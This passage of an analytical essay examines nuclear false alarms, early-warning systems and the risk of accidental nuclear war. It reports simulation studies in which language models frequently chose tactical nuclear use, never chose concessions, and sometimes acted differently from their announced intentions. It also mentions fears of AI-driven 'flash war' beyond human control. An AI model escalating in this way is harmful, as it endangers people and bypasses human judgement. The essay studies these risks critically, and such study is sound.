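A similar case occurred in the Soviet Union less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Ground controllers had been tracking an American reconnaissance aircraft in the area, and when the two planes crossed on radar they followed the wrong one. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, but no one on the ground reconsidered. Flight plans would have helped less here than in Iran, since the airliner was far from its planned route. Petrov served in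 the same armed forces, so his case alone is a poor basis for a general rule about human judgement.

Bläsius and Siekmann draw no such rule and conclude that neither people nor machines can be said to decide better in case of doubt. They grant that machines can use far more data in a given time and that people, for now, are better at judging what the data mean. A human decision may depend on who is on duty and in what state of mind, while a machine's may depend on which features a programmer chose or which examples the system learned from. Nobody can foresee how those choices will affect the result in a particular alarm. Two anecdotes are limited evidence, but they are enough to support this modest conclusion.

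Petrov is a counterexample to the bidt article's bolder claim that the crew "can only believe what the machine delivers", but his example will not easily apply to newer systems. He could doubt Oko because he had worked on its software and knew how it failed. An officer who receives a figure from a neural network, a program that has learned patterns from data, may have no such knowledge. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) describes a case from conventional war in which the American Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, although human operators were supervising it.

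### The case for AI in early warning

Messmer still thinks that AI could make warning systems safer. A program can find patterns faster than people and take in more of the data, which could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (a 2023 post on russianforces.org) also concedes that AI seems useful for assessing complex situations.

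The incidents give this view some support. In 1995 a letter, and in Iran a flight plan, contained the information that would have cleared the object, but the crew did not have it or did not use it. Software that automatically compares every radar track with announced launches and scheduled flights would address this failure, and it would hardly need to be intelligent. It would not have helped Petrov, because his problem was a misleading view of Montana, which a satellite in a different position could remedy.

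Difficulties begin when the program has to do more than look things up. Messmer distinguishes systems that follow fixed rules, whose decisions are consistent and repeatable, from neural networks, whose decisions are hard to explain. A neural network also needs many examples to learn from, and there have been very few nuclear crises. One trained on peacetime data or other kinds of crisis may misread the signals in a nuclear crisis. Oko had a similar problem because it had been in service for less than a year and had never operated during an autumn equinox.

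Nazir and Imtiaz describe a proposal called "default-to-delay", under which a system that receives anomalous data slows the process down instead of speeding up the alert, as Petrov did by hand. The design is sensible, but a real missile would keep approaching during the delay, so a state can accept the delay only if it is prepared to wait and retaliate later. Bläsius and Siekmann think such a state should wait in any case.

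The two sides partly agree. Bläsius and Siekmann accept AI for reconnaissance and political assessment, and Messmer wants all nuclear powers to keep it out of launch decisions. They disagree about how useful the time saved by AI is. If software identifies an object two minutes sooner, officers have two more minutes to think, but they can use that time only if they can check the software.

### Language models in simulated crises

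AI could also influence a decision without being used in the sensor systems. In 2018 the German armed forces started a project called Preview, which uses AI to predict crises and wars from news, trade data, intelligence and other sources. Bläsius and Siekmann find no sign that Preview is linked to nuclear warning, but they imagine that officials meeting to assess an alarm might have such a system at hand, and that a forecast of war would make them more likely to believe the alarm. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, could have the same effect if officials consulted them.

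Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how such models behave in a nuclear crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games in which each side led a fictional nuclear power. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

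In 95 percent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models differed:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

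No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so someone who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

This is partly because the game's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

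The study has a more basic limit for Bläsius's question, because it contains no false alarms. No model had to decide from satellite or radar data whether a missile was there, and every attack that a model learned of had taken place in the game. The nearest equivalent was a built-in accident. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had made the move knew about the change. Such accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and they caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. But the opponent then had to work out whether a real attack was deliberate, while Petrov had to work out whether there was an attack at all. Nazir and Imtiaz are therefore comparing two different tasks when they set Payne's results beside Petrov's decision, and they are generalising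 from three models in one game when they write that the results "proved" AI systems do not observe the taboo on nuclear weapons.

A larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation. The models chose from a fixed list of responses and had no opponent to beat. In the escalation scenarios, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Nuclear use alone never exceeded 1.9 percent. These are shares of single answers, so they are not directly comparable with Payne's shares of whole games, in which a model had many turns to make such a choice.

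Jensen and colleagues also put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. Bläsius and Siekmann worry that the response to an alarm may depend on which officer is on duty. With these models, it could also vary when the same officer asks the same question again.

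## From past false alarms to the risk of war

Every false alarm so far has ended without a nuclear launch, so Bläsius needs a further argument to get from these incidents to a war. In a passage of his 2026 book that Marischka quotes, he makes the general claim that if the probability of an event stays above zero permanently, the event will happen with one hundred percent certainty, and the only question is when. Marischka finds such statements compelling and takes the title of his review from this one, but it is false as stated.

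### Whether a war is certain to come

Suppose that the chance of an accidental nuclear war is the same every year, and call it p. Suppose also that the years are independent, so that a quiet year makes the next one neither safer nor more dangerous. The chance of getting through one year without war is then 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. The chance of a war within n years is therefore

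1 − (1 − p)^n

For any p above zero, this comes as close to 1 as one likes if n is large enough. In this case Bläsius is right, but the time it takes varies enormously:

| Yearly chance of war | Chance within 50 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | about 6,931 |
| 0.1% | 5% | about 693 |
| 1% | 39% | about 69 |
| 2% | 64% | about 34 |

The statement fails if the yearly chance of war falls quickly enough. For example, if the chance in year n is 1/(n + 1)², it is a quarter in the first year, a ninth in the second and a sixteenth in the third, and it never reaches zero. The chance of avoiding war for ever is then 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on. This product approaches one half, so the chance that war ever happens is also one half. If the years are independent, war is certain only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit. Bläsius could correct his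 sentence by writing "above some fixed minimum" instead of "above zero".

Governments have changed the real risk, though it does not follow such a simple formula. The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air in 1968, the day after one crashed in Greenland, and took its bombers off high alert in 1991, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a 2015 fact sheet by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

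Bläsius's reasoning would also prove that nuclear disarmament is certain, since its probability is above zero too. Whether nuclear war happens depends on which comes first. If war had a constant chance of 0.1 percent a year and the abolition of nuclear weapons 0.4 percent, war would come first in about one case in five. Halving the yearly chance of war would reduce this to one in nine. Lowering the risk can therefore prevent a war as well as postpone it. Bläsius's sentence, taken literally, rules out prevention, so his own proposals make sense only if he does not mean it literally. Marischka himself points out that states could at least dismantle their nuclear weapons in a better future.

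### The same alarm in a crisis

Bläsius is on firmer ground when he argues that a false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis. The reason is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

odds of attack after the signal = odds before the signal × (chance of the signal if there is an attack ÷ chance of the signal if there is none)

If a warning signal is 1,000 times more likely during a real attack than without one, it raises an estimated attack probability of one in a million to 0.1 percent. If a crisis has already raised the estimate to one in a thousand, the same signal raises it to about 50 percent.

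A second sensor can greatly reduce the estimated probability of an attack. If the radars would miss a real attack only one time in a hundred, an empty radar screen lowers the probability from 50 percent to about 1 percent. But if the enemy had missiles that evaded radar half the time, the empty screen would lower it only to about 33 percent. Bläsius's doubts about independent checks therefore matter most in a crisis.

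American procedure may have made the effect worse. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two of them justified high confidence in an attack. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, compare the strategic intelligence to the prior estimate in Bayes' rule. In a crisis, this intelligence would already have been positive, so a single faulty sensor could have been enough to justify high confidence. The procedure gave political tension the same weight as a satellite signal, although tension is much weaker evidence because most crises pass without an attack. Blair added that in a nuclear crisis NORAD was prepared to count even an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

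One false alarm came at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile that would hit the area of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 in the morning. They had been running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, other radars that should have covered the same area were not operating, and the office that normally announced passing satellites had been given other work because of the crisis. NORAD learned that nothing had exploded at Tampa before anyone acted on the report. The case supports Bläsius because the crisis had removed a safeguard as well as making an attack more believable. But it also shows that even during the crisis, officers did not act at once on a report of one missile.

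Bläsius applied the argument to Ukraine in February 2022. Three days after the invasion, Russia put its deterrence forces on high alert. Staack and colleagues wrote the next day that the assessment team might now mistake a false alarm for an attack. They expected the danger to grow if NATO joined the fighting. They also feared cyberattacks, because the attackers can rarely be identified and each side would blame the other. In such a conflict, they wrote, errors in warning systems "can very easily lead to an accidental nuclear war".

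The direction of this argument is right, but "very easily" overstates the effect. Bayes' rule requires the prior probability of the specific attack that the warning system reports. NORAD's computers reported a mass strike on the United States in 1979 and 1980. Fear that Russia might use a battlefield nuclear weapon in Ukraine could rise a good deal without such a strike becoming much more likely. No nuclear war has followed the invasion, but a few years without one are little evidence against a risk of 1 percent a year.

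### Luck running out or safeguards working

Russia had also raised its nuclear alert in 2014, when it annexed Crimea, and no nuclear war followed. In *Atomkriegsrisiko aus Versehen und Ukraine-Krieg*, the German version of their paper, Staack, Bläsius and Schwalb (2022) compare this to getting away with a risky manoeuvre in traffic, after which a driver may take more risks until he has a serious accident. The comparison suits leaders who choose to issue nuclear threats better than it suits false alarms, because nobody chooses a false alarm and engineers usually try to remove the cause afterwards, as NORAD did in 1980.

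The Union of Concerned Scientists accepts part of both the optimistic and the pessimistic readings of the near misses. Several things must go wrong before a missile is launched by mistake, and in most incidents only one or two did. No such launch has happened, which suggests that the safeguards keep the chance small. But each failure leaves fewer safeguards in place, and failures are frequent. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs. Five of the six safety devices on one bomb were defeated, and only the sixth held.

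Which of them is right depends on whether safeguards fail independently. If five safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently, all five will fail together once in 100,000 times. If a single event can disable all five, the chance of them all failing is the chance of that event. In the NORAD alarms, the faulty computers did not affect the sensors, so the most important check was independent of the error. Petrov had no such check during the minutes he took to decide.

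The record is too incomplete to settle the matter. NORAD has not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s, according to Barrett and colleagues, and Bläsius and Siekmann note that many Cold War incidents became known only decades later. Some of the most dramatic details, including Petrov's reasons and Brzezinski's telephone calls, come from what people recalled years later. Incidents that remain secret could include some worse than the known ones, but also hundreds that a duty officer quickly dismissed.

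After the alarm of November 1979, Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. His remark supports Bläsius on how often alarms happen. But complacency also makes an accidental war less likely, because officers who have seen many false alarms are slower to believe the next one. The same complacency may make them careless about what causes the alarms.

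### An attempt to calculate the risk

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate the risk of accidental war rather than argue about luck. They built a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For a false alarm to start a war in quiet times, it must first reach a Threat Assessment Conference. Officers must then escalate it to the conference that includes the president, or its Russian equivalent, and the leader must decide to launch. The yearly rate of such wars is the rate of alarms multiplied by the probability of each later step. They then add up the rates for false alarms in quiet times, false alarms in crises, and nuclear terrorism that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. If the total rate is x a year, the chance of war within t years is 1 − e^(−xt).

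In a crisis, a minor alarm may also count as a serious one if nobody can clear it before time runs out. Barrett and colleagues assume that officers need about 3.5 minutes on average to clear such an alarm, and that the chance it is still open after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5). They estimate that American decision time in a crisis would most likely be about 20 minutes for intercontinental missiles, which would leave only 0.3 percent of alarms open. For missiles from a nearby submarine, their most likely value is about 3 minutes, which would leave about 40 percent open.

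Most of the other inputs come from a small number of events. The *Appendix and Supplement* to the article gives the assumptions about leaders:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Alarms that reach a Threat Assessment Conference | 0 or 2 a year | American figures, 1977–1983 |
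| Chance that a leader launches, in quiet times | One third on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket |
| Chance that a leader launches, in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100%, one half on average | No cases |

Because the inputs are uncertain, Barrett and colleagues had a computer draw values from these ranges 10,000 times. The yearly chance of an accidental war averaged 2 percent, with a median of 0.9 percent, and 90 percent of the results lay between 0.02 and 7 percent. When they assumed that no leader would launch in quiet times, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

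That range is too wide to decide between Bläsius and his critics. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the low end of the range would mean a 1 percent chance of war within 50 years, and the high end a 97 percent chance. Barrett and colleagues calculate that the 37 years without such a war, from 1975 to 2012, give statistical grounds for rejecting only a yearly chance above 8 percent.

The weakest inputs are the ones about leaders. Barrett and colleagues first assume that every probability of launching is equally likely, then adjust for the cases in which a leader held back. With one such case, the average probability is one third. Few people would believe that a president who receives a single doubtful alarm on an ordinary day launches that often. If Podvig is right that the Norwegian alarm never reached Yeltsin, there are no such cases and the method gives one half, so a less alarming history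 produces a higher probability of launch. Similarly, when they reduce the number of past alarms, the risk falls by less than one would expect, because there is also less evidence that officers stop alarms.

Barrett and colleagues also assume that Russian procedure is equivalent to American procedure. If Russia waits for nuclear explosions on its territory before launching, as Podvig believes, a large part of the calculated risk disappears. On the other hand, they leave out many ways the system could fail, and they warn readers to rely more on the ranges and trends than on specific values. They compare their result with an estimate by Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, that nuclear deterrence fails at a rate of about 1 percent a year from all causes. In his *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman calls the present risk of full-scale nuclear war unacceptably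 high. Given what is at stake, someone who thinks the true figure is a hundred times lower could still agree with him.

### Reasons to expect a rising risk

Bläsius and Siekmann expect the risk of accidental nuclear war to rise sharply in the coming years and decades. Since nobody knows the present level of risk, they can at best show that it will rise, not by how much, and some of their reasons are stronger than others.

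They emphasize hypersonic missiles, which shorten the time for a decision. But submarines near the coast had already shortened it to almost nothing. Barrett and colleagues use zero as the most likely decision time for such a submarine attack on Russia. Hypersonic missiles add to the risk mainly because they can change course, which leaves officers less certain about the target and about whether an attack is under way.

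The growing number of nuclear states is a better reason. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and a country with a small arsenal and a hostile neighbour may feel unable to wait for the first explosion before retaliating. Any new warning systems these states build will also be prone to errors nobody has seen before, as Oko was in its first autumn.

Cyberattacks may be the most serious added risk. An intruder could feed false data into a warning system, and bidt describes how deepfakes, convincing artificial images and voices, could place false superiors in the conference that judges an alarm. An attacker might deliberately recreate the error of 1980, when a faulty chip put hundreds of missiles on the screens. Officers exposed that error by comparing the screens with the sensors, but a capable attacker would try to corrupt both. Marischka points out that a few weeks after the book appeared,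 news came of Anthropic's AI model Mythos, which finds software weaknesses very quickly. Defenders can also use such a model to fix these weaknesses, and outsiders cannot tell how vulnerable the warning systems are.

The argument from climate change has the most steps. Bläsius and Siekmann expect uninhabitable regions, refugees and water shortages to cause more political crises, in which alarms are more dangerous. This is plausible for nuclear-armed neighbours that share a river. A crisis between two states without nuclear weapons would not affect how an officer at NORAD judges an alarm unless it drew in the great powers.

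In the book, Bläsius adds an arms race in AI to his argument. He expects automatic decisions to dominate at every level of warfare, and warns of a "flash war" in which AI systems respond to one another's cyberattacks faster than people can intervene. Marischka praises his clear view of escalation but notes that the explanation of AI stops abruptly at neural networks, the technology behind most current systems. Bläsius instead refers readers to the internet, with footnotes to the German Wikipedia. Marischka thinks this was probably the right choice, because Bläsius goes on to document how uneasy AI researchers have become. The omission is still serious for an author whose authority comes from computer science. Readers learn in detail why an older program misreads an invoice, but must take the loss of control over newer ones largely on trust. Marischka also objects that Bläsius cites mostly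 older men of high military or scientific rank, gives little space to the power of private companies, and needed a more careful editor.

### What he proposes, and the case for launch on warning

Bläsius wants states to give up launch on warning and to rule out automatic decisions on nuclear weapons. He also calls for lower alert levels, fewer weapons, shared warning data and better communication between nuclear powers. Staack and colleagues cite General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, as a model. They write that his conversation with his Chinese counterpart during the transition from Trump to Biden averted the danger of an accidental nuclear conflict. They offer no evidence that such a conflict was close, but a telephone call is easy to make and could provide the contextual knowledge that an officer lacks.

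Some of these measures require another state's cooperation. Schneider (2024) concludes in *Deutschland und die Zukunft der nuklearen Rüstungskontrolle* that Russia is no longer prepared to cooperate on limiting nuclear arsenals. But a state can give up launch on warning or keep people in charge of its weapons on its own. In 2023 American politicians introduced a bill to bar federal money for systems that could launch nuclear weapons without adequate human control. Marischka reports that Bläsius nonetheless doubts whether such limits can last.

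Barrett and colleagues calculated the effect of two steps on the median yearly chance of accidental war:

| Measure | Neither country | One country | Both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping missile submarines far from the other's coast | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Lowering the alert level half of the time | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The second row follows almost directly from the assumption that a country on lowered alert will not launch in response to a false alarm. The first row is more informative because it shows how much of the calculated danger comes from the shortest warning times.

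Defenders of launch on warning share the worry about a disarming attack. A first strike could destroy missiles in their silos and cut the leadership off from its forces. An enemy can plan on this only if he knows that his victim will not launch immediately. Barrett and colleagues suggest that defence planners may keep their intentions vague for this reason. Lower alert levels could also be dangerous in a crisis, because both sides might race to restore their readiness, and the first to finish would have a reason to strike. Baum, one of the model's creators, therefore wrote for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, that researchers should study how the two measures affect other risks, including deliberate war, before anyone recommends them. The political mood also favours deterrence. In *Die nukleare Zeitenwende der NATO*, Kamp (2025) considers the hope of a world without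 nuclear weapons to have failed and discusses how NATO could strengthen its deterrent.

Bläsius and Siekmann reply that the survival of humanity must not depend on the decision of one person or one machine. This principle is hard to reject, but it does not answer the objection, because a deliberate nuclear war would also be one person's decision. The second-strike capability they describe at the start of their article is a better reply. If submarines at sea can still destroy the attacker, a state gains little deterrence by also threatening to fire its silo missiles within minutes, and it takes on the whole risk of a false alarm. This argument works well for the United States, but less well for a state with few submarines, or one whose surviving crews might never receive an order because its leaders were dead. Such a state would have to protect its command system before it could safely promise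 to wait.

Podvig has proposed keeping some of the deterrent effect by having both countries secretly take their forces off alert most of the time, so that "the attacker could never determine the right moment for his attack". Barrett and colleagues warn that one country might learn to detect the other's alert level first, and they recommend that teams playing the enemy continually test the secrecy.
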